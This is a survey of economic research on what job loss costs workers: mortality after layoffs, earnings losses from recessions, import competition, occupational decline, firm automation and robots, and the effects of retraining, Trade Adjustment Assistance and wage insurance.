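In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter matched the Pennsylvania payroll records to federal records of deaths up to 2006. They studied men who had the same main employer from 1974 to 1979, comparing those who left in mass layoffs with other men of the same age whose earnings in the 1970s had been similar in level and stability.

From 1987 to 1993, about 5.2 of every 1,000 displaced men died each year, compared with 3.7 of every 1,000 other men. After adjusting for age and past earnings, Sullivan and von Wachter estimated that displaced men's risk of dying was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the first years after the layoff, and 10 to 15 percent higher 20 years later. If the later increase lasts for life, a man displaced at 40 loses 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Most of that loss probably comes from the smaller, later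 increase, because few men die in their forties. Men displaced in their sixties showed little long-run effect.

Some men who died during a layoff might have been wrongly counted as having lost their jobs, so the researchers left out anyone who died in the year of the layoff. Employers might also have dismissed men who were already ill, so the researchers repeated the comparison for whole firms, including the men who kept their jobs. The results were consistent with the main estimates, so the increase in mortality is probably an effect of losing the job.

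How job loss raised mortality is less certain. Men with larger earnings losses had larger increases in mortality. Judging by the link between pay and mortality in the same data, lower average earnings could account for 50 to 75 percent of the long-run effect, and less stable earnings for another 20 to 25 percent. But that link may not be causal, and the records don't show who lost health insurance.

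Pennsylvania may also have been an extreme case. Its recession was so deep that Davis and von Wachter expect smaller effects in most other times and places. Studies of Sweden and Norway also found more deaths after job loss, although over shorter periods. A Finnish study found no increase. British dockworkers, who had kept their jobs through the 1970s under a guarantee, were no more likely to die than similar men.

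### Losing a job in a recession

The Pittsburgh figures suggest that timing matters. Davis and von Wachter tested this with national Social Security records for a 1 percent sample of men. They estimated the losses of men aged 50 or younger who were displaced in each year from 1980 to 2005, compared with similar men who kept their jobs for at least three years.

The average displaced man lost the equivalent of 1.7 years of pay over 20 years, after discounting. The loss was much larger if unemployment was high when he lost his job.

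| National unemployment rate in the year of displacement | Loss in years of old pay | Loss as a share of expected earnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 5% | 1.06 | 9.9% |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 | 10.9% |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 | 10.7% |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 | 14.4% |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | 19.8% |

Men who lost their jobs in recessions earned 39 percent less than expected in the first year, compared with 25 percent less for men who lost them in expansions. These shortfalls shrank at roughly the same rate, and 10 to 20 years later they were still 15 to 20 percent for men displaced in recessions and about 10 percent for men displaced in expansions.

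The last row of the table is based on only about two years, 1982 and 1983. Unemployment explains only about a quarter of the year-to-year variation in losses. The figures are probably somewhat high, as are others that compare displaced workers with those who kept their jobs. The estimates fall by about a quarter when the comparison group also includes men who left their jobs for other reasons, though Davis and von Wachter argue that the true loss is closer to the higher estimates.

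Women lost 1.5 years of pay on average, slightly less than men. Older men lost the largest share of what they could still have expected to earn. Men aged 51 to 60 lost 24 percent, while those under 41 lost less than 10 percent. Older workers had also fared worst among printers and telephone operators. But recessions hurt men in their twenties especially badly. They lost 4.0 years of their previous pay, which was low, if displaced in a recession, and 1.7 years if displaced in an expansion.

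### Workers facing Chinese imports

*Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2014) studied how competition from Chinese imports affected workers, whether or not they lost a job. It added up what each of about half a million American workers earned from 1992 to 2007 and compared workers by how exposed their 1991 industry was to that competition. Exposure was the growth in an industry's imports from China over the period, divided by what Americans had spent on its products in 1991.

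Each percentage point of exposure cost a worker 6.9 percent of one year's pay over the 16 years. Among manufacturing workers, exposure was 7.3 points at the 75th percentile and 0.6 points at the 25th. The more exposed worker therefore lost

6.9 × (7.3 − 0.6) ≈ 46 percent of a year's pay

relative to the less exposed one.

Imports might have grown fastest in industries that were in trouble for other reasons, so the researchers used only the part of the growth they could predict from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries. They also adjusted for each industry's spending on computers and high-tech equipment, so differences in technology are unlikely to explain the result. They found almost no loss among people who had worked in the same industries from 1976 to 1991, before the imports arrived.

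The loss of 46 percent of a year's pay is not directly comparable with Davis and von Wachter's 1.7 years, because it is an average over everyone who started in the industry, including those who kept their jobs. It also compares heavy exposure with light exposure, not with none. The competition built up over many years, so in that respect these workers' experience is closer to mechanisation than a mass layoff is.

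Workers in industries exposed to imports had earnings in almost as many years as other workers, but they earned less in each. They spent less time with their original employer and in their original industry, and jobs elsewhere in manufacturing made up for only about half of that lost time. Low-wage workers tended to move to other factories, where imports often threatened them again. High-wage workers could usually change employers with little loss. According to the working-paper version of the study (2013), they were also less likely to leave during a mass layoff, which suggests many left under better conditions. Mass-layoff studies, by contrast, had found fairly similar losses across different kinds of workers.

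### European countries

Losses among displaced American workers may not be a good guide to losses in Europe. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau and co-authors, 2022) compared countries and, according to *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025), found that losses tend to be lower where the welfare system is more generous.

Earlier studies of single countries fit this pattern less well. Sullivan and von Wachter's review reports small losses in Austria, more persistent ones in Sweden, and Norway in between, although Sweden's welfare system is among the most generous. The studies used different methods, so they are weak evidence against a direct comparison. Wage bargaining varies too, and Janssen (2018), cited by Hanushek and colleagues, found larger losses where it was flexible than where it was rigid. With so few countries, it is hard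 to say which institution makes the difference.

### Where the loss comes from

A displaced worker can lose money by being out of work, by joining an employer that pays everyone less, by moving to a lower-paying occupation, or by losing a job that suited them unusually well, which economists call a lost match.

To separate the employer from the match, researchers study people who change jobs. If most people who join a firm get a raise and most who leave it take a cut, the firm probably pays a premium to everyone. The model is roughly

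log wage = worker's part + employer's part + match + error

where the worker's part follows a person from job to job. The match is whatever a worker earns at one firm beyond what the first two parts predict. Suppose a machinist earns 25 percent less after a layoff, and the new firm generally pays 10 percent less than the old one. The employer then accounts for about two-fifths of the loss, and the rest comes from the match, a lower-paid role, or both.

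**Time out of work** seems to matter most in the first few years. Davis and von Wachter conclude that most of the overall loss comes from lower wages or shorter hours, since most displaced people find work again. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) used data on hourly wages and also found that lower wages were the main cause. According to Hanushek and colleagues, Fallick and co-authors (2025) found instead that losses depend strongly on whether a worker goes a long time without a job. Both findings can be true if people who are out of work for a long time return to worse jobs.

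The studies disagree most about how much of the wage loss comes from moving to a lower-paying employer. Lachowska and colleagues attribute only 17 percent to it. Seventy percent of their displaced workers moved to firms that paid the same wage premium or a higher one, and still took large wage cuts. In Germany, Schmieder and co-authors (2023) attribute nearly half of the wage loss to lower-paying employers, and Hanushek and colleagues about 40 percent. German employers may differ more in what they pay, but the data also differ. The German records give daily pay without hours, so a move to a firm with shorter hours would look like a move to one with lower wages.

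**Occupation** is harder to isolate as a source of the earnings loss. Raposo and co-authors (2021), also cited by Hanushek and colleagues, attribute 37 percent of the average loss to job titles. The Pennsylvania study could compare only industries, not occupations. Six years after losing their jobs, factory workers who had found new factory jobs earned 18 to 20 percent less than expected, and those who had left manufacturing earned 38 percent less. Some of that difference may exist because the workers who couldn't find another factory job had the worst prospects anyway.

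Lachowska and colleagues estimate that more than half of the wage loss came from losing the particular match between worker and employer. Jacobson and colleagues had suspected something similar, because even factory workers who found jobs in exactly the same industry lost 20 percent of their earnings. They doubted that the loss was only a union premium, since it appeared in many industries. They also doubted that it was only the value of training at the old firm, because displaced workers' pay would then have grown unusually fast as they learned their new jobs, and it did not. A large match effect does not explain what made the old job valuable.

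These shares matter for automation because a layoff at one firm leaves jobs in the same occupation at others, while a machine may eliminate those jobs everywhere. Hanushek and colleagues looked for a similar effect among German workers whose industries faced growing imports. These workers lost more on average than those in industries with growing exports, but losses in the two groups overlapped heavily.

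### The typical displaced worker

All these estimates are averages. Hanushek and colleagues studied how individual losses varied among 15,500 West Germans who lost their jobs when firms with at least 50 employees closed between 2000 and 2005. Using only closures avoids the problem of employers choosing whom to dismiss.

The study matched each worker with 20 people who had not lost their jobs. These people were of the same sex, had the same education, industry and occupation, and had the most similar earnings over the previous five years. The study then weighted them so that their combined earnings before the closure matched the worker's as closely as possible. This "synthetic control" estimates what the worker would have earned without the closure.

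The average worker lost 1.26 years of pay over the five years after the closure. But the most common loss was about three months' pay (0.28 years), and 3,631 workers (23 percent) earned more than their synthetic controls. At one heating and air-conditioning firm that closed in 2000, 30 workers lost an average of 38 percent of their old pay in the third year. About a third had sharp losses immediately, while others lost nothing.

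Workers with no training beyond school lost an average of 1.9 years of pay, compared with 0.8 years for those with degrees. Women lost 1.6 years on average and men 1.1. But 22 percent of women and 26 percent of men lost less than one month's pay over the five years. Together, all the characteristics the researchers could observe, including workers' old firm and occupation, explained only 17 percent of the variation in losses.

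Some of the remaining variation must be chance, because anyone's earnings drift away from those of similar people. To check this, the researchers built synthetic controls for people who had not lost jobs, and found much smaller gaps between their earnings and those of their controls. The same characteristics explained about 70 percent of the variation in the synthetic controls' earnings, so those estimates were not mostly noise.

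Hanushek and colleagues call the quarter of workers with the smallest losses "adjusters" and the quarter with the largest "casualties". Nearly three-quarters of adjusters were in full-time work within a year, and more than 60 percent had changed industry immediately. Among casualties, 30 to 40 percent were out of work in each of the first four years. Those who worked earned about 60 percent less than expected, and lower-paying employers accounted for only about 20 percentage points of that loss. The contrast remained among 855 pairs of workers matched by firm, occupation, sex and approximate age.

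The design of *Job loss is not always a disaster but for some it is* can't show that moving quickly to a new job prevents large losses. Hanushek and colleagues grouped workers by how much they lost, and someone who is out of work for two years will almost by definition be in the group with large losses. The researchers suggest that adaptability, contacts, timing and luck explain who does well, but their records don't measure any of these.

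Their conclusion that most workers recover quickly is also too strong for their figures. When they divided the workers into ten equal groups by size of loss, the six groups with the largest losses did not, on average, return to their expected earnings within five years. The most common loss also differs from the median, the loss of the worker in the middle. Davis and von Wachter report that in American data the median worker loses about as much as the average one, and for longer. It is safer to say that some workers lose almost nothing, many have moderate losses that last for years, and a minority lose most of their earnings.

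No single figure can therefore describe the "typical" displaced worker. The average is useful for calculating the total loss, which was about 19,500 years of pay for 15,500 workers losing an average of 1.26 years each. But it is a poor predictor of any one worker's loss, and knowing the worker's age, schooling and occupation improves the prediction only a little. Losses probably varied similarly among the workers in the historical estimates. Cockriel's figure of up to 2.2 years of wages for American shoemakers, for example, averages men who found decent work in another trade with men who ended up as labourers.

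## Workers replaced by robots and computers, from 1980

Mass-layoff studies cannot show how much of a worker's loss comes from technology, so economists have looked for ways to measure who was exposed to it. They have used shrinking occupations, firms' spending on automation, the number of robots in each industry and the wording of job advertisements. The losses they report range from a few weeks' pay to two years' pay. Much of the difference arises because some estimates average over everyone who was exposed and others only over those who lost their jobs.

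### Swedish occupations that shrank

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, by the economist Per-Anders Edin and four colleagues, follows Swedes whose occupations lost many of their jobs in the three decades after the mid-1980s. The researchers counted an occupation as declining if its employment in the United States fell by more than 25 percent over that period. They used American figures because the later Swedish ones often combine small, shrinking occupations with growing ones. The American figures separate typists, whose numbers fell sharply, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. In 1985, 13 percent of Swedish employees worked in occupations that went on to decline, including typists, office telephone operators, seamstresses and machine fitters.

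Edin and colleagues' main sample was 877,324 people aged 25 to 36 in 1985, young enough that none had reached 65 by 2013. They added up each person's earnings from 1986 to 2013 and compared people in declining occupations with others of the same sex, age, education and county who had earned about as much in 1985. Men's test scores from military enlistment provided a check on this comparison. Men in declining occupations had scored lower on average, but the difference disappeared among men who were similar in these ways.

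People in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less and worked about six months less over the 28 years. When the researchers also compared people in similar occupations and industries, the losses were about 2 percent of earnings and two months of work. The stricter comparison is less likely to pick up other differences between workers, but it also captures less of the decline, since employment in the declining occupations fell by roughly a fifth relative to the others, compared with roughly a third in the first comparison.

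The same loss looks much larger when measured against starting pay, at between 1 and 2.2 years' worth, because these workers were young in 1985 and their pay grew. On average, they earned almost 40 times their starting annual pay over the period.

Edin and colleagues regard the loss of 2 to 5 percent as an upper limit, because workers in other occupations probably gained from new technology, which widens the gap between the two groups. But people who left declining occupations may have pushed down pay in the ones they moved to, which would make the estimated loss too small. When the researchers excluded occupational groups in which only some occupations were declining, the estimate rose to between 3 and 6 percent.

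The losses built up slowly. In the stricter comparison, there were no losses in the first five to ten years, and losses were larger during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s. People whose occupations shrank because of technology lost about as much as people whose occupations shrank for other reasons.

### Typists and cashiers

The lowest-paid third of workers in each declining occupation lost much more, about 8 to 11 percent of their earnings and 1.2 to 1.4 years of work, even though a simple theory predicts the opposite.

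In the theory, everyone can work as either a typist or a cashier and chooses whichever pays them more. Suppose demand for typists falls and their pay drops by a quarter. A weak typist who earned $20,000 and could earn $18,000 as a cashier switches, and loses 10 percent instead of 25. A brilliant typist who earned $40,000 is unlikely to be an equally brilliant cashier. If she could earn only $22,000 as a cashier, she keeps typing for $30,000 and loses the full 25 percent. So the best typists should lose most, as long as changing jobs costs nothing.

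Edin and colleagues then assumed that finding a new job takes time, and takes longer for people who would be worse at the new job. Weak typists must also be weak cashiers, or they would have become cashiers in the first place. They face a long search, so they stay and take the full pay cut. Some of the best typists would also make good cashiers, and they find work quickly.

Finally, the researchers added layoffs that hit typists at random. A weak typist who is laid off now has to look for another job, and loses more than if she had stayed. This version predicts that the lowest-paid and highest-paid typists will both leave the occupation more often than those in the middle. The lowest-paid leave because they lose their jobs, and the highest-paid because they have better options elsewhere.

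The Swedish records roughly fit the model. The lowest-paid and highest-paid workers were both more likely to leave declining occupations than those in the middle, although the estimate for the highest-paid is imprecise. People who left did no better than those who stayed, which makes sense if many had not left by choice. But Edin and colleagues chose this version of the model because it matched their results, so the match is not independent evidence. The lowest-paid third spent 63 more days registered as unemployed. Unemployment and retraining together explain only about a fifth of the work they lost, and the records do not show what they were doing the rest of the time.

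### Dutch firms that automated

An occupation can shrink for decades with little change at any one workplace. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) studies workers whose own employer automates. It uses a Dutch government survey of how much firms pay outside specialists for automation, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. Because firms tend to spend in bursts, the researchers looked for years when a firm's automation spending, as a share of its costs, was at least three times its average in other years. Of 35,567 firms, 29 percent had at least one such year between 2000 and 2016.

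*Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) compares workers at automating firms with workers at firms that automated at least five years later. It leaves out firms that never automated because automating firms add jobs faster than others, although their growth slows markedly around the time they automate. The study matched about 100,000 people who had worked for an automating firm for three years or more with people in the same sector who had earned about the same.

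Over five years, the workers at automating firms lost 9 percent of one year's pay. The working-paper version, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020), put the loss at 10 percent and shows how it grew:

| Year | Loss, as a share of annual pay before automation |
| --- | --- |
| Year of automation | 1% |
| One year later | 1.5% |
| Two years later | 2% |
| Three years later | 2.5% |
| Four years later | 3% |
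| Total | 10%, or about €4,000 |

The loss came from time out of work, about 13 extra days over the five years. Daily pay for those working hardly changed, whereas lower wages caused most of the losses of American workers after mass layoffs. Unemployment and other benefits replaced about 15 percent of the lost earnings. In the fifth year, workers at automating firms had a 12.5 percent chance of leaving, compared with 8.8 percent in the comparison group. A few retired early.

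These are averages over all the long-serving workers, including those who stayed. If one worker in ten bore the whole loss, each lost most of a year's pay. Older workers, workers with mid-level education and those in small firms lost more. People hired within the previous three years lost nothing on average, perhaps because they had fewer skills that were useful only at that firm, or because employers had hired them with the new system in mind.

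Bessen and colleagues ran the same test on bursts of spending on computers and found that workers lost no earnings and were no more likely to leave their jobs. Their data cover only hardware and begin in 2000, when many offices already had computers, so the result is weak evidence of how the first office computers affected typists.

The effects may differ in other countries. Tiedtke (2025), in *Automation, Firm size and Skill Groups*, used a similar method to study Portuguese firms that imported automated machinery. After automating, small firms added jobs while large ones cut them, and the changes favoured less-educated workers in routine jobs over highly skilled ones. This doesn't directly contradict the Dutch result, because a firm's total number of jobs can rise even as some of its existing workers leave.

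### German workers and robots

Germany is one of the most heavily robotised countries in the world. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) followed 720,562 people aged 22 to 44 who worked in German manufacturing in 1994 and had been in their jobs for at least two years. The researchers measured each person's exposure by how many robots per thousand workers their industry added over the next 20 years. As in the study of Chinese imports, they used only the part of this growth that they could predict from robot growth in seven other European countries.

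Exposure to robots varied widely by industry. Car makers added more than 100 robots per thousand workers. The worker at the 75th percentile of exposure was in an industry that added 26, and the worker at the 25th percentile was in one that added 5.5. The table shows how the more exposed worker fared over the 20 years relative to the less exposed one ("ns" again means not distinguishable from zero).

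| Where the person worked | Days of work | Earnings, as a share of one year's pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same plant, same occupation | +71 | +13% (ns) |
| Same plant, different occupation | +101 | +31% |
| Other employer, same occupation | −124 | −45% |
| Other employer, different occupation | −18 (ns) | −7% (ns) |
| Total | +30 (ns) | −9% (ns) |

Overall, robots had no measurable effect on how long these people worked or how much they earned. But robots made them more likely to stay at the same plant, often in a new role. In regions with more robots, workers who stayed at their plants tended to move into occupations that paid more and involved less routine work.

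The third row of the table is the main bad news. A machine operator who loses a job because a rival company did well can look for another operator job, but robots had made those jobs scarcer across the whole industry. Dauth and colleagues conclude that workers who had to leave their plants lost a good deal and did not easily recover. That is plausible, but part of the 45 percent appears only because people who stayed at their plants had no earnings elsewhere. We can't tell from the table how much a typical leaver lost.

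The effect on pay depended more on occupation than on education. At the higher level of exposure, machine operators lost about 41 percent of a year's pay over the 20 years, and workers in processing and maintenance lost about half as much. Engineers, scientists and managers may have gained slightly.

Employers may have kept people partly because dismissing them was expensive. In regions with more union members, robots had twice as large an effect on whether workers stayed at the same plant. But the difference is within the margin of error, and such regions may differ in other ways. If the difference is real, German unions and labour law worked a little like the British dockers' guarantee.

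As in the telephone exchanges, young people found fewer openings. Dauth and colleagues compared German regions and found that about half of the factory jobs lost to robots were ones that young people starting work would otherwise have filled. Many started in service jobs instead. Young workers in regions with more robots were more likely to have degrees and less likely to have completed apprenticeships. The researchers think these young workers may have ended up better off, but their estimates of individual earnings cover only people who were already working in 1994.

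### Moving to a lower-paid occupation

Many shoemakers and telephone operators who lost their work moved to lower-paid occupations as their old ones disappeared, but this also happens to workers whose occupation survives. Braxton and Taska (2023) offer an explanation in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*. Suppose a drafter who has always worked on paper loses her job in a recession. Other firms are still hiring drafters, but the new jobs require design software she has never used. She takes a lower-paid job where her existing skills are still useful.

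Braxton and Taska used nearly all the job advertisements posted online in the United States to measure how much the demand for computer and software skills had grown in each occupation. They combined this with the occupations and pay that people reported in the government's survey of displaced workers. Their summary of the research compares occupations by how much these skill requirements grew from 2007 to 2017. Workers displaced from the occupations where the requirements grew fastest lost the most pay, mainly because many of them switched occupation.

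They estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. That is a share of the lost earnings, not of the job losses. The drafter lost her job because of a recession, and technology made her earnings fall further. Technological change may also explain part of what other economists have called a lost match between worker and employer, since a worker with outdated skills may be worth more to the old firm than to any new one.

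Technology can hurt existing workers even when it helps their occupation. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to separate inventions that replace workers from inventions that help them do more. Using American administrative records, they found that inventions that replace workers predicted lower earnings and more job losses for workers at every level. Inventions that help workers were followed by more jobs and more total pay in an occupation, but they predicted losses for older and highly paid people already in it, presumably because those people had the most to lose when their experience went out of date.

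Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, have also estimated how much technology adds to the harm of losing a job. Lichtenberg (2026) describes their research note in the *Fortune* article *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*. Mei and Rindels used long-running government surveys that followed more than 20,000 Americans, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s. They identified the occupations that technology shrank most in each decade since 1980 and looked at people who lost jobs in them.

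Over the ten years after they lost their jobs, these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. By these figures, about half the shortfall came from losing a job at all and half from losing it in an occupation that technology was shrinking. That is close to Braxton and Taska's 45 percent, although the two estimates measure different things. The 10-point figure is probably somewhat high, because comparisons with never-displaced workers usually overstate the loss.

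The Goldman economists also blame occupational downgrading: workers displaced by technology tended to move into more routine jobs that needed fewer analytical and social skills. They took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers, and their pay fell by over 3 percent more. Those displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 bought homes later and were less likely to be married at any given age than people who had never lost a job.

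Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as other people displaced by technology, because they changed occupation more readily and moved into more skilled work. The bank's economists find this reassuring for new graduates facing AI, but their figures cover only people who lost a job. A graduate who never gets a first job because employers have stopped hiring would not count as displaced, and a lack of hiring was mostly how automation affected young people in both the telephone exchanges and the German factories.

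### Fewer promotions

People can also lose from automation without changing jobs. A production worker's job is worth more if it often leads to a supervisor's, and less if the supervisors' jobs disappear, even if this year's pay is the same. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, call the total the job's "career value", which is roughly

career value = pay this year + discounted average career value of the jobs it leads to

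The researchers weight each possible next job, including staying in the current one, by how often people move into it. They measured these moves using more than 18 million American résumés posted on job boards between 2000 and 2017, and combined the résumés with government data on wages in each occupation and place.

Between 2000 and 2016, higher wages added about $16,100 to the average career value, but worse chances of moving up reduced it by $12,500. Production workers in 2004 often went on to jobs in management or engineering. By 2016 they did so less often, and more of them moved to jobs that paid the same or less.

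Petrova and colleagues estimate that one more robot per thousand workers cut local career values by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. They used the spread of robots in Europe to predict the spread in America. About two-thirds of the loss came from lower wages and a third from poorer chances of moving to a better-paid occupation. The effect was concentrated in areas with a lot of manufacturing. Workers with 6 to 20 years of experience lost more than those with less or more experience, and a college degree gave little protection.

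Career value is a forecast for an average worker in a given occupation and place, not a record of what particular people earned. People who post résumés online may also change jobs more often than others. Still, it suggests that studies of displaced workers miss some of the cost, because they don't count people who keep their jobs but are never promoted.

### Slow decline and sudden layoffs

American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs earned 10 to 20 percent less than expected over the next 20 years. The Swedish loss was only 2 to 5 percent, but the two results are compatible.

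One reason is that the Swedish figure includes everyone who started out in a declining occupation. Suppose one worker in five loses their job because of the decline, each of them loses 15 percent of their future earnings, and the rest lose nothing. The average loss is then 3 percent, even though the people who lost their jobs did as badly as victims of a mass layoff.

Slow decline probably also means that fewer people lose their jobs. An employer that needs fewer typists each year can often rely on attrition, and the typists have time to find something better. In Sweden, when employment in an occupation fell by 10 percent relative to other occupations, its original workers were about 7 to 9 percent less likely to still be there in 2013, but their career earnings were only about 1 percent lower. Among workers aged 37 to 48 in 1985, earlier retirement accounted for about half of the lost work.

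The Dutch evidence is similar. *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the study by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, concluded that automation works more gradually than mass layoffs and displaces far fewer workers. Over five years, workers at Dutch firms that automated lost about a tenth of a year's pay, while workers at West German firms that closed lost more than a year's pay. A closure also puts all of a firm's workers on the local job market at once, competing for the same vacancies.

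Sweden has strong unions and spends heavily on helping people find work, which may have kept losses down. But when Edin and colleagues made a similar comparison using American data, they also found modest average losses, though the estimates were less precise.

A slow decline did not protect everyone. The lowest-paid Swedes lost 8 to 11 percent of their earnings, about the same share that American men lost when they were laid off in years of low unemployment.

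## What retraining and income support did for displaced workers

In 1962 Congress passed two laws to help displaced workers. The Manpower Development and Training Act paid to retrain people who had lost their jobs to new technology. The Trade Expansion Act created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for workers displaced by imports. Economists know much more about the trade programme, although it was never meant for workers replaced by machines.

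### From automation to trade

By the mid-1960s, Congress had shifted the first law's money from people who had lost steady jobs to the poor, according to Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* The economist Orley Ashenfelter studied people who trained in 1964, just before the shift. In the second year after training, the courses raised earnings by about 4 percent for white men, 12 percent for minority men, 18 percent for white women and 29 percent for minority women. The men's gains later shrank, while the women's lasted at least five years.

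According to Aho and Bayard (1984), in *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance*, Congress adopted TAA to win labour's support for cutting trade barriers, after the head of the steelworkers' union proposed such a programme in 1954. Workers, their union or their employer petition the Labor Department, and an investigator decides whether imports or a move of production abroad caused the layoffs. Workers on an approved petition can get up to three years of government-funded training, with extended unemployment benefits while they study. Between 1974 and 2016 petitions covered about 8.2 million workers, and the department approved about 63 percent of them.

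From 1988 Congress also put more money into retraining displaced workers in general, but the typical course was short and cheap. An experiment in Texas in 1984 and 1985 cost about $3,000 per man and $1,300 per woman. It raised women's earnings by nearly 34 percent and men's by about 8 percent, although the men's gain was not statistically significant. Most of the men received only help looking for work, and nobody followed the participants long enough to see whether the gains lasted.

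### Which courses paid

The best evidence on classroom retraining comes from Washington State. *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2002) matched payroll records to college transcripts for about 97,000 people who lost jobs between 1990 and 1994 after at least three years with their employer. About 16,000 of them earned credits at a community college, a public college that offers courses of up to two years.

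People who took many courses, especially non-technical ones, had slower wage growth before they enrolled. The researchers therefore estimated a separate earnings trend for each worker and measured how far earnings rose above it with each extra credit. The table shows the gain from a full academic year of courses.

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All courses | 9% | 13% |
| Technical courses | 14% | 29% |
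| Other courses | little or none | little or none |
| All courses, workers aged 35 and over | 7% | 10% |

The technical courses included maths, science, health care, trades such as air-conditioner repair, and software development. The other courses included business, sales, humanities and basic skills. Women gained most from technical courses but took only about a third of their credits in them, while men took more than half of theirs. About a third of the gain from technical courses came from higher hourly pay and the rest from longer hours. The average student completed only two-thirds of a year, so the typical gain was smaller than the gain shown in the table.

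Other displaced workers may not have gained as much. Among men under 35, 43 percent of those who enrolled had already studied beyond high school, compared with 28 percent of those who did not enrol. Even a single credit seemed to raise earnings by more than one class plausibly could. The researchers took this as a sign that people who enrol differ from those who don't, and left that initial increase out of their main estimates.

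Workers also lose earnings while they study. Full-time students under 35 earned 60 percent less than similar workers who did not enrol, and older students earned 75 percent less. These figures are upper limits on the loss caused by studying, because some people probably enrolled only after failing to find work. For older men, the return to society on a year of courses was 10.8 percent a year if studying cost them no earnings, and 3.9 percent if it cost them the full amount.

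Older workers also have less time to recover the cost. Jacobson and colleagues calculate the value of training to a worker as

value = annual gain × (1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^*N*) ÷ *r* − cost

where *N* is the number of years left to work and *r* is the interest rate. If training costs $10,000 and adds $2,000 a year, then at 2 percent interest it is worth $40,000 to a 30-year-old who will work for 35 more years and $15,700 to a 50-year-old who will work for 15. The fall in enrolment with age therefore makes economic sense, and it leaves out the workers who usually lose most from displacement.

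### Two verdicts on Trade Adjustment Assistance

The Labor Department's national evaluation of TAA was discouraging. Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, sampled participants from 26 states who lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006. They matched these participants with manufacturing workers from the same areas who had claimed unemployment insurance over the same period, and interviewed both groups over about four years.

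Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, compared with 6 weeks for the comparison group, but they earned much less than that group.

| Year after job loss | TAA participants | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $3,053 | $15,728 |
| 2 | $9,574 | $22,561 |
| 3 | $13,548 | $20,999 |
| 4 | $15,917 | $19,189 |

Participants in their twenties or younger had roughly caught up by the middle of the third year, but older ones were still behind at the end of the fourth. Only 37 percent of those who trained for an occupation were working in it. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, which argued for letting the programme expire, reports that a companion study estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant and found that participants themselves were $26,837 worse off.

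But the comparison was probably unfair to TAA. Nearly all the participants had received the extended benefits, which start only after ordinary unemployment insurance runs out, usually at 26 weeks. Most had been without a steady job for months, while the comparison group included people who had found work quickly. When the researchers compared participants only with people who had also used up their unemployment insurance, participants were more likely to be working in the last quarter of the study and earned about the same. Schochet and colleagues consider this comparison too favorable to TAA, since the promise of extra benefits may have led some participants to stay out of work longer. Many trainees also finished their courses during the 2008–09 recession, after most of the comparison group had found jobs.

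Benjamin Hyman found a way to avoid choosing a comparison group by hand. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Hyman used the fact that the Labor Department assigned petitions to investigators mostly according to who had time, and that some investigators approved many more than others. Suppose one approves 70 percent of petitions and another 50 percent, and the first one's workers later earn an average of $1,000 a year more. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the extra 20 percent of approvals must account for the whole difference, so each approval is worth

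$1,000 ÷ 0.20 = $5,000 a year.

Investigators sometimes specialised in particular industries, so Hyman compared workers within the same narrow industry and adjusted for each investigator's experience in it. The data covered about 300,000 displaced workers in 24 states and Washington, D.C. Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while training, but after ten years had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers. About two-thirds of the gain came from working more and a third from higher pay. A simple comparison of approved and denied workers would have shown approved workers earning $964 less a year.

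By the tenth year, approved workers no longer earned more than the others, except in states with longer training courses. Hyman suspects that the short courses taught skills that soon went out of date, although states with longer courses may have differed in other ways. In areas with high unemployment, approval made workers 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local job market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

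The $50,000 is an average over everyone on an approved petition, whether or not they used the programme, so Hyman considers it an underestimate. But the national evaluation found that only about half of eligible workers took part. If the whole benefit went to them, they gained about $100,000 each, nearly four times what workers in the sample had earned in a year before losing their jobs. That seems too much for courses that mostly lasted two years or less, so the true effect may be smaller. The method also measures the effect only for borderline petitions, whose approval depended on which investigator handled them.

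Hyman attributes the evaluation's weaker results partly to its short follow-up and the recession. The short follow-up can't be the whole explanation, because Hyman's approved workers were ahead within about three years of the decision on their petition, while the evaluation's participants were still more than $7,000 a year behind in their third year. The choice of comparison group probably matters more. TAA probably helped some workers, though by less than Hyman estimates, and it worked best for people who were young enough to use the new skills or willing to move.

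### Topping up a lower wage

Retraining delays a return to work, which is expensive for someone with few working years left. In 2002 Congress created wage insurance as an alternative to TAA for workers aged 50 and over. It paid half the difference between a worker's old wage and a lower new one for up to two years, with a maximum of $10,000 in total. A machinist who had earned $40,000 and took a job at $30,000 would receive $5,000 a year.

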